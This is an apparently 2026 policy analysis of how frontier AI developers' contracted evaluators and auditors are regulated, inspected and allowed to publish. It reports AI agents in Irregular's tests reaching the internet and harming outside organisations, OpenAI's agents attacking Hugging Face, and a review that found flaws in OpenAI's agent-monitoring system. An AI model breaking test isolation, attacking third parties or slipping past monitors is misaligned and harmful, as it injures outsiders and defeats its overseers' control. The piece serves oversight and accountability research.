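The FRONTIER Act would regulate some contractors strictly and others hardly at all. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a subcontractor that carries out part of an independent verification organization's (IVO's) assessment "shall stand in the place of" the IVO for that work. The subcontractor must meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. An organisation applying for an IVO licence must also name its proposed subcontractors and describe the qualifications of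 the people who would do the work, so officials could object before the work starts.

These duties would not have covered Irregular's tests, because the developers hired Irregular directly. Under the bill, a large developer should use a third party to assess its risks and safeguards, and its report on each new model must state to what extent it did so. But the bill sets no independence standard for that third party, so a developer could use a firm that it partly owned, as long as the firm was neither its compliance auditor nor its IVO.

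The yearly compliance audit would reach contractors indirectly. The auditor's check on whether senior staff can enforce the safety framework must cover contractors as well as employees. After a case like Irregular's, the auditor could ask who at the developer approved the test set-up and whether that person had the authority to stop the test. However, the bill doesn't expressly let the auditor inspect a contractor's systems, and its penalties for refusing access apply to the developer. Developers would need to write a right of inspection into their contracts.

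Incident reporting has a similar gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The definition includes "loss of control" of a model, which might cover the Irregular cases, but the bill does not define the phrase. A contractor has no duty to report, although it could use the channel the bill would open to the public. If a contractor discovered a breach and said nothing for a month, the developer's 72 hours would begin only when the developer found out. A contractual duty to tell the developer within a day would solve most of this problem. A legal duty to also tell the government would prevent the two companies from keeping the incident to themselves.

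Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information it receives.

Under the Code, a developer may skip the external test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also skip the test if it searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help more evaluators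 qualify. The Code also asks developers not to retaliate against external evaluators for testing released models in good faith.

### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's report shows how developers saw this work a year before the Irregular cases. It says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal processes but do not replace them. Developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative, and give them only the minimum information necessary. The report lists independence of judgement among the features of a good assessment, but an assessor can hardly choose independently what to examine if the developer decides the timing and depth of the assessment and what information to provide.

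The report calls for assessors to show that they can protect a developer's confidential information before they receive it. It covers protecting other people from the model during a test in much less detail, and lists secure environments for testing dangerous abilities as an area for further work. The company says that no customer's systems were breached and no customer's data leaked in the Irregular cases. The organisations harmed were outsiders that had never agreed to take part, so security requirements for evaluators need to protect outsiders too.

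The Forum also acknowledges the limits of each method. A review of a test's design can't catch mistakes in how the evaluator runs the test, and documents show what people intended to build, which may differ from what they built. An auditor who read only the plan for Irregular's test might have approved it.

### Auditing a contracted evaluator

An audit of a contracted evaluator would begin with the contract. The auditor would check whether it states who decides on internet access, who confirms that a test is isolated, who can stop the test, and who pays if an outsider suffers damage. The contract should also let the developer's auditor inspect the evaluator's systems and records. If the evaluator and the developer describe their duties differently, the auditor can point out the misunderstanding before it causes harm.

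The auditor should then inspect the test system, because sampling results is a poor way to find a rare failure. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, an auditor who read 500 randomly chosen transcripts would have less than a 5% chance of seeing an incident, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. But the open connection was part of the test system, so the auditor could have found it by trying to reach an outside website from a test machine. The auditor should repeat this check whenever the system changes, and recheck invented names before each run, since people register new domains every day.

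Irregular says a typical set of tests involves at least thousands of simulations and has to be finished in about 48 to 72 hours. The auditor should ask whether that leaves enough time for safety checks, and who agreed to the deadline. After a fault, the auditor should find out which published results came from the affected runs. A model that had internet access took a different test from the one the developer described, so its score may be wrong even if it harmed nobody.

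To assess security, the auditor would examine how the evaluator stores models that have few safeguards, who can use them and how it detects a breach. Irregular points out that ordinary monitoring software is of limited use in a hacking test because it flags most of the model's legitimate actions as attacks. An alarm triggered by any connection outside an approved list would avoid this problem, and it should go to someone who is not running the test.

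The auditor could examine incident reporting by recording when a past incident happened, when the evaluator noticed it, and when the developer, the victim and the authorities each learned of it. If there has been no incident, the auditor could run an unannounced drill. Irregular itself recommends that companies agree in advance on how to share transcripts and other evidence, since negotiating this during an emergency wastes time.

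The review of conflicts should cover everything the evaluator does for the developer, including building test systems, advising on safeguards and reselling products. It should also cover the evaluator's owners. For example, Irregular's investors include Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, so an auditor would ask whether either firm owns shares in the developers that Irregular tests.

Four developers used Irregular, and four separate audits of it would be wasteful. In accounting, when a supplier such as a payroll company handles records for many clients, an independent auditor examines the supplier's controls and writes a report that the clients' own auditors can use. The report lists the controls that each client must operate for the supplier's controls to work. A similar report on a contracted evaluator could state that the developer must confirm that the test system is isolated before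 handing over a model. The developer's compliance auditor could then check whether the developer did so.

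## Who decides what an auditor may publish

An audit helps outsiders only if they learn what the auditor found. Developers have good reason to see a report before the public does, because it may contain mistakes, or secrets that a rival or an attacker could use. But a developer that can change the report to fix these problems may also be able to make it more flattering, and readers usually see only the final version.

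### Four powers over a report

A developer may have the power to correct facts in an auditor's report, remove secrets from it, approve its text, or block its publication. Agreements often combine these powers. A survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, listed possible arrangements for outside evaluators' findings, ranging from evaluators publishing without the company's approval once the model was released to the company reviewing the report and publishing it itself.

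A developer can correct facts in a draft audit report without compromising the auditor's independence, as long as the auditor decides which corrections to accept. An auditor that has spent two weeks inside a company will get some things wrong, and the people who built the system will notice. But comments on facts can turn into comments on wording. Suppose a draft states that the developer "skipped" a test, and the developer asks the auditor to write "deferred". If the developer ran the test a month late, both words are defensible but give readers different impressions. The developer should make such comments in writing, and the auditor should keep them so that somebody can later check what changed and why.

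An auditor can also remain independent when the developer removes secrets from the report, but this requires more conditions. The contract should list the kinds of information the developer may remove. The report should show where text was removed and why, and the auditor should be free to state whether the gap weakens a conclusion. Someone other than the developer must also be able to check the removed text, because otherwise the developer could remove anything by calling it a trade secret.

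Even an honest developer will find it hard to decide what to withhold. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a rival could learn from the amount of computing used to develop a model, but a reader may need that figure to tell whether a law covers the model. Removing an auditor's methods also does damage, because readers need them to judge whether a test measured what the evaluator claims. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how they measured it and why that approach fits the purpose.

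An auditor's opinion is not independent if the developer has the power to approve the text, because readers can't tell whose judgement they are reading. Even if the developer never withholds approval, an auditor who knows that a manager must approve the report has a reason to write one the manager will like. Approval rights may be fine for a private consulting report or a joint research paper, but nobody should present the result as an independent audit.

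The power to block publication has the same fault, and it also distorts the public record. If ten audits produced four adverse reports and developers blocked three of those, the public would see seven reports, one of them adverse, and would conclude that auditors find serious problems 14% of the time when the true figure is 40%.

An auditor could briefly delay publication to give the audited company time to fix a flaw. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days before they describe a flaw in public. The delay should have a fixed end, and a regulator should have the report in the meantime.

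An opinion piece in the Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. The auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any material disagreement would stay on the record. This seems better than leaving the decision to the developer or the auditor, because developers have a reason to withhold too much and auditors may not realise how useful a technical detail is to an attacker.

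### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

The best documented case is the inquiry that followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, carried it out on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods and findings.

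On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models involved and their behaviour. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover and asked for one of the questions, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned fixes. The inquiry therefore examined how the agents behaved and was not an audit of the company.

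After the planned two days, the investigators returned on 5 and 6 August to ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and on 15 and 16 August because they had reported that the data was incomplete. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have seen about 22% of the transcripts they eventually read.

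The investigators also checked whether the larger set was complete. They randomly sampled 100 messages that agents had sent and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. This check gives readers much better grounds for trust than a developer's assurance that it has handed over everything. However, OpenAI still retrieved all the data, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.

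METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators acknowledge that the copies made errors, tended to adopt the reviewed agents' point of view, and might have misled them without their noticing. Using a rival company's model for part of the analysis would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed the transcripts to leave its offices.

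OpenAI had a very broad right to redact any non-public information. The investigators could still describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, and the two sides looked for wording to mark each redaction. The report also opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

Readers can see some of what they are missing. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model in the attack was trained and used. This omission is more serious because readers might want to know how closely the model resembled OpenAI's products.

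OpenAI commented on more than factual accuracy and confidential information. In response, the investigators edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", though they stand by their conclusions. They write in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction.

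This admission is unusually candid, and it makes the report more trustworthy than one written under the same pressure that didn't disclose it. But readers still can't tell which sentences the pressure affected. The admission also shows that a developer can influence a text without a contractual right to approve it, as long as it decides whether there will be another inquiry. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". A law requiring developers to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove much of this worry.

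### A pilot with stricter terms

In the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI, under tighter terms, for a separate pilot review of the system that monitors the company's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

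The pilot dealt with weaknesses that an attacker or a misbehaving agent could exploit, which was a good reason to keep details out of the summary but much less reason to stop the evaluators from stating that something was missing. Readers can't tell a summary with invisible redactions from a complete one, so they have to discount it without knowing by how much. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

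### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

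Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while those firms learn how its models operate and build a working relationship.

An inexperienced firm will make more mistakes, which is a good reason to let Anthropic comment. It does not justify requiring Anthropic's approval, because the firm can correct mistakes once Anthropic points them out. The two sets of terms also give a new firm a reason to be agreeable, if it earns the freedom to publish through good relations. It is unclear whether Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as new.

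OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot did not follow that practice.

Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies often use such clauses, and how much this one restricts an evaluator depends on the definition of "confidential". If it covers everything non-public that an evaluator learns inside the company, the developer effectively has a right to approve nearly every finding, even though that right isn't written into the contract.

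The evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in the open letter that also asked that evaluators have no other significant business with developers. By October it had more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Independent control of findings would mean that companies could not require approval of a report or block it. It could still allow redactions, as long as the evaluator decides its own conclusion and readers can see that conclusion.

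### The November agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo published the most detailed terms so far, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can assess them. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot. However, "may request" does not settle who prevails if Apollo thinks OpenAI requested a redaction because a finding is embarrassing, and no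 outsider appears to be responsible for deciding.

The other agreements give the public less. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which in effect lets OpenAI block publication on that subject. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

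OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the same week, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A developer defending a lawsuit has an extra reason to care how an outside report describes its conduct, so it is more important to settle publication terms before the work begins.

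### Delivery and redaction under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace some of these private terms with legal ones, and it would protect an independent verification organization's (IVO's) assessment much better than it would protect a compliance audit. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, an IVO sends its full report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer can't keep a bad finding from the government. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

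The developer may redact an IVO's report only as far as "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The public copy must describe and justify the redactions. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review of any redaction they consider too broad. The Under Secretary must complete the review within 30 days and may read the full report to do so.

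Neither the IVO nor a member of the public has a right to request a review of redactions, although the IVO is the body most likely to know that a redaction hides something important. The clause also sets no consequence if the Under Secretary finds a redaction unjustified. The Attorney General could presumably seek the bill's daily penalties, because the developer would have failed to publish a proper copy. Journalists could not obtain the full report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts these reports.

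The bill would also make it illegal for an IVO to drop a serious finding to please a developer. The IVO may not knowingly leave out a material fact, and its lead partner must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

A compliance auditor's report goes only to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the officials. It must also justify the redactions and give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But the Attorney General, who would have to enforce the law, has a right only to the redacted version. The bill doesn't limit these redactions to what is reasonably necessary or provide a way to dispute them, although the Under Secretary may write rules on redactions in both kinds of report.

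The 30 days begin only when the developer receives the report, and the bill's section on compliance audits contains no provision that would reveal that a developer had replaced an auditor over a harsh draft. American listed companies must announce a change of financial auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the departing auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Congress could apply the same rule to compliance auditors at very little cost.

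Sending an IVO's report to both parties at once does not prevent pressure at the draft stage either, because the IVO may show the developer a draft beforehand. The bill requires the IVO and the developer to keep the materials that support a report for five years. The Under Secretary's regulations could clarify that these materials include drafts and the developer's comments on them.

| Arrangement | What the developer may remove | Whether readers learn of it | Other control over publication | Source |
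|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry | Any non-public information | Yes, for redactions important to the conclusions | Comments on emphasis and tone | METR |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Sensitive information | Evaluators could not tell them | Public summary only | CNA |
| Anthropic, evaluators it has worked with | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Evaluator decides what to publish | Reuters |
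| Anthropic, new evaluators | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Anthropic may approve the report | Reuters |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, on request | Yes, with the effect on conclusions | Limits on using what staff say | thezvi |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Listed kinds of information | Yes, with reasons | Developer receives the report first | U.S. House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Listed kinds, if reasonably necessary | Yes, with reasons | Officials can review redactions | U.S. House of Representatives |

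### Staff who speak to auditors

Some facts about a developer are never written down, so an auditor can learn them only from employees. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

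Apollo also may not publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to find a log that proves it or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Some such rule makes sense, since financial auditors also look for other evidence before they rely on what an employee tells them. But when there is no written evidence, the company can keep an employee's account out of the report by declining to confirm it, and that is when the account would be most useful.

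Employees may have become more cautious anyway. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. In posts quoted in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the company had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside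 safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

OpenAI gives a very different account. Its public statement, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it remained committed to embedded assessors. It gave no more specific reasons, as Associated Press noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the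 Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to decide between these accounts, and in a post written after 23 November thezvi still left open whether the dismissals were justified. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule during a conversation that the company asked for. Whichever account is true, a cautious employee might well decide to tell an auditor as little as possible. Staff know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, that at least two of them say OpenAI objected to their contacts with outside organisations, and that the company has not explained what they did wrong.

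The FRONTIER Act gives compliance auditors and IVOs access to a developer's personnel, but neither of the sections that set up the two audits protects an employee who speaks to them. An employee could probably use the bill's public channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but a skipped test or a misleading answer to an auditor would rarely count as such an incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem, but the law does not mention outside auditors. An employee might therefore be safer complaining to the attorney general than answering an auditor's question, which is a strange incentive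 if audits are supposed to find problems early.

A better rule would let auditors interview any employee in private. Employees would not breach confidentiality by giving an auditor, in good faith, information the auditor has a right to see. The auditor would still have to keep the company's secrets, so a developer would lose little protection against rivals. If a developer dismissed someone within, say, a year of such a conversation, it should have to give written reasons and show a regulator or court that the conversation was not one of them. OpenAI could then have defended its decision with evidence, without publishing confidential details about its former employees.

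## Licensing, inspecting and penalising auditors

An auditor that breaks a conflict-of-interest rule usually knows about the breach before anyone else. If it secretly owns shares in the developer, it still collects its fee and readers still trust its opinion. A ban on such conflicts therefore needs somebody who can discover the breach and impose a penalty larger than the gain. Enforcement must also cover auditors with no conflicts, because an independent auditor can still be careless or incompetent.

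### The tools of enforcement

A government can start by setting entry requirements for auditors, which keep out firms that plainly lack skill or independence before anyone is harmed. But regulators can judge only credentials and plans at that stage. Audit teams in Gujarat needed recertification every two years under the old scheme, and many still reported false readings.

An inspector can check a finished audit by reading the auditor's working papers and judging whether the evidence supported the opinion. This costs much less than repeating the audit, and it can reveal skipped steps and weak reasoning. It is less likely to reveal invented evidence, and it hardly works if the auditor was not allowed to keep notes.

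Repeat testing, as in Gujarat, guards against invented evidence because a second team collects the evidence again. To make this possible for an AI model, the developer would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested, with the same safeguards.

A regulator that finds bad work can withdraw the auditor's licence, which ends all income that depends on the licence. Regulators hesitate to use such a heavy penalty, so they usually need smaller ones as well, such as fines or a ban on new clients.

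Finally, people who suffer harm can sue the auditor. Courts can award far more than most regulators can fine, and victims don't have to wait for a regulator to act. However, a lawsuit comes only after the harm, and an auditor can pay no more than its assets and insurance will cover.

### Three regimes compared

The FRONTIER Act, California's SB 813 and California's AB 1405 differ greatly in their rules for licensing, inspecting and penalising auditors. The table covers only the FRONTIER Act's rules for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

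| Tool | FRONTIER Act, IVOs | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Compulsory federal licence | Voluntary state designation, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |
| Inspection of finished audits | Officials may request reports and supporting materials; no schedule | Yearly report by each IVO; no inspections required | Investigation of alleged violations |
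| Repeat assessment | Under Secretary may order one | Absent | None described |
| Withdrawal | Compulsory on any of six findings | Suspension or termination, under procedures due by 1 January 2028 | Removal from the registry |
| Fines on the auditor | Absent | Absent | Referral to the Attorney General or another enforcer |
| Lawsuits | Immunity for catastrophes, with one exception | No immunity | No immunity described |

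In the U.S. House of Representatives text, an applicant for an IVO licence submits a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will check that developers carry out its recommendations, and how it will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" acceptable safeguards. Nobody yet has methods that can ensure this, so an Under Secretary who took the words literally might license no one. More likely, the Under Secretary will accept the best methods available, and the licence will then give more assurance than it should.

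The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
3. A material change has compromised its independence from the industry.
4. A model it verified lacks, or has lacked, acceptable safeguards, unless an exception applies.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
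6. It has failed to comply with its duties under the bill's section on verification.

The bill's rules must also state when corrective action is mandatory, so the Under Secretary may be able to set a milder response for some faults. Expert panels could advise on granting and revoking licences.

The power to order a repeat assessment is useful but loosely drafted. The Under Secretary may use it to check an IVO's findings, to see whether the developer has made the recommended changes, or to respond to a significant change in risk. But the clause doesn't require any repeat assessments, state who pays for them, or stop the original IVO from checking its own work. It also lets the Under Secretary make the developer "obtain" the assessment, which suggests the developer could choose the assessor. The Under Secretary should instead choose a different IVO, and select some of the assessments to be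 repeated at random so that no IVO can predict which ones will be checked.

Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would also report to it each year on the IVO market. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, assess their capacity and independence, and recommend changes. It could tell Congress if IVOs as a group had become too close to the industry, which a regulator looking at one IVO at a time might miss. It could not discipline an IVO, though, and its first report would probably contain little because it is due a year after enactment, when few developers are likely to have hired an IVO.

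The bill provides almost no means of licensing, inspecting or penalising compliance auditors. They don't need a licence, so the Under Secretary cannot withdraw one, and the bill's fines apply to developers. The bill also doesn't require anyone to keep a compliance auditor's working papers, so an inspector would have little to examine.

California's SB 813 lists reasons for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. According to the text on GovBuddy, the Government Operations Agency must have procedures to consider failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Unlike the federal bill, SB 813 does not list a failure of the assessed model as a reason, and the agency may decide that a failing deserves no penalty. Losing the designation may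 have little effect on an IVO, since no developer has to hire one.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write two levels of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a higher one for safety, according to an analysis for the Assembly's privacy committee. AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it. The enacted law instead has the agency draw on existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs. Without a state standard for the audits themselves, the agency may find it harder to prove that an auditor's work was inadequate.

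AB 1405 applies more broadly and has a lower entry requirement. Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit must register, provide information and pay a yearly fee, but the official digest on CalMatters mentions no test of competence. Enforcement seems to depend mainly on complaints, which people can submit through the registry. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency passes the complaint to the state's accountancy board, which must investigate and report back.

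A developer that received a lenient opinion has no reason to complain about it, so complaints must come from others. AB 1405 helps by forbidding auditors to retaliate for certain kinds of whistleblowing by their own employees, who are often the only people who know that their firm skipped a test. The FRONTIER Act has no similar protection for an IVO's staff.

### What the threat of losing a licence encourages

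The fourth ground for revocation does not apply if the IVO shows that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. The IVO must also show that the model's safeguards were inadequate because the developer did not carry out that remedy, and not because of any deficiency in the IVO's work.

This gives an IVO a strong reason to report faults and to recommend remedies that are certain to work. But an IVO could protect itself by reporting 80 weaknesses when only five matter, or by recommending that the developer withdraw a model whenever there is doubt. Developers may then stop taking the recommendations seriously. An IVO may also refuse the riskiest developer as a client, although that developer most needs examining.

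The exception could discourage an IVO from admitting its own mistakes. In a hypothetical case, an IVO approves a model's safeguards in March and discovers in June that it missed a weakness. It sends a supplemental report within the seven days the bill allows, and the developer fixes the problem the following week. But the model lacked adequate safeguards for three months, and this was not because the developer ignored advice. A literal reading of the bill would therefore require the Under Secretary to revoke the IVO's licence.

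The IVO therefore has a reason to convince itself in June that the weakness is too small to report. Hiding a serious weakness is also a ground for revocation, but that penalty can apply only if somebody discovers the concealment. Congress could remove the problem by protecting an IVO that promptly corrects an honest mistake, unless its original work was grossly careless.

### Immunity from lawsuits

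The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims for loss resulting from a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is that people who are seriously physically injured, or the representatives of people injured or killed, may sue if the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and can't demand the IVO's documents until it has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. As a matter of law, an IVO that followed the bill and the regulator's rules and recommendations has not committed wilful misconduct.

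This protection is very broad. If an IVO knowingly approved a dangerous model and a cyberattack then destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO. The immunity covers only catastrophes, which the bill defines partly by a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an IVO could face an ordinary negligence claim over an accident that injured 20 people but not over one that injured 200. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan does not mention the immunity.

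The argument for immunity is that few organisations would do the work without it. Suppose a catastrophe that would cause $100 billion of damage has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year, and a court would make the IVO pay a tenth of the damage. The IVO's expected cost is $10 million a year, which may well exceed its fee. An insurer would struggle to price this risk and might refuse to cover it.

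Unlimited liability would also deter the wrong firms. A large accounting firm could lose billions, but a small company with $5 million of assets could lose only those assets. If the chance of losing them were 0.1% a year, its expected loss would be $5,000 a year. The large firm might stay out of the market while the small one entered and took little extra care.

This is a good argument against unlimited liability, but it doesn't justify immunity for gross negligence. Congress could cap damages at, say, ten times the IVO's yearly fee and require insurance up to the cap. The insurer would have its own reason to check the IVO's work. German law similarly caps an auditor's liability to a listed company it audits at €16 million for ordinary negligence, but sets no cap for gross negligence.

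Immunity also departs from the rules for company auditors. The SEC does not consider an auditor independent if its client has agreed to cover its losses from lawsuits over the audit, because the auditor then has less reason to be careful. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs much the same protection by law. Because following the regulator's rules would be a complete defence, an IVO would have little legal reason to look for dangers the rules don't mention, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes so quickly.

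Research on company auditors suggests that both liability and reputation matter. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) found signs of better audits, and higher fees, when American companies first sold shares to the public, a point at which auditors face stricter liability than in an ordinary year. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) studied Japan, where lawsuits against auditors played almost no role. After regulators suspended the audit firm ChuoAoyama for two months in 2006 over a client's fraud, about a quarter of its clients left. Reputation can therefore discipline an auditor without lawsuits, but only if clients want to be known for honest accounts and can switch to another auditor.

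### How the inspector of company auditors works

The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, is the closest American model for a body that inspects AI auditors. A firm must register with it before auditing a listed company. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose some audits that look risky and others at random, then examine the hardest parts of each and question the people who did the work.

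The PCAOB publishes deficiencies in individual audits without naming the client. It keeps criticisms of a firm's general quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix problems but makes it harder for clients to compare firms. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that companies did not seem to use the published reports when choosing auditors.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. BDO USA, one of the larger firms, kept its registration despite a rate of 86% in 2023. These figures show that experienced auditors often fall short of mature standards. The share of company accounts that were wrong can't be inferred from them, because inspectors deliberately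 look for risky audits and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct.

Several studies suggest that inspection improved audits. Because some countries would not admit PCAOB inspectors, Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors open to inspection with auditors that were not, all with foreign clients listed in the United States. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors criticised a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm gave more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to surprising profit figures after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

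These studies are observational, and other reforms that followed the Enron scandal at about the same time could explain the results. The differences between countries and the gradual start of inspections make that less likely, but don't rule it out. The results seem most relevant to compliance audits, where an inspector can compare the auditor's opinion with records. An inspector would find it harder to show that an auditor had misjudged whether safeguards were adequate.

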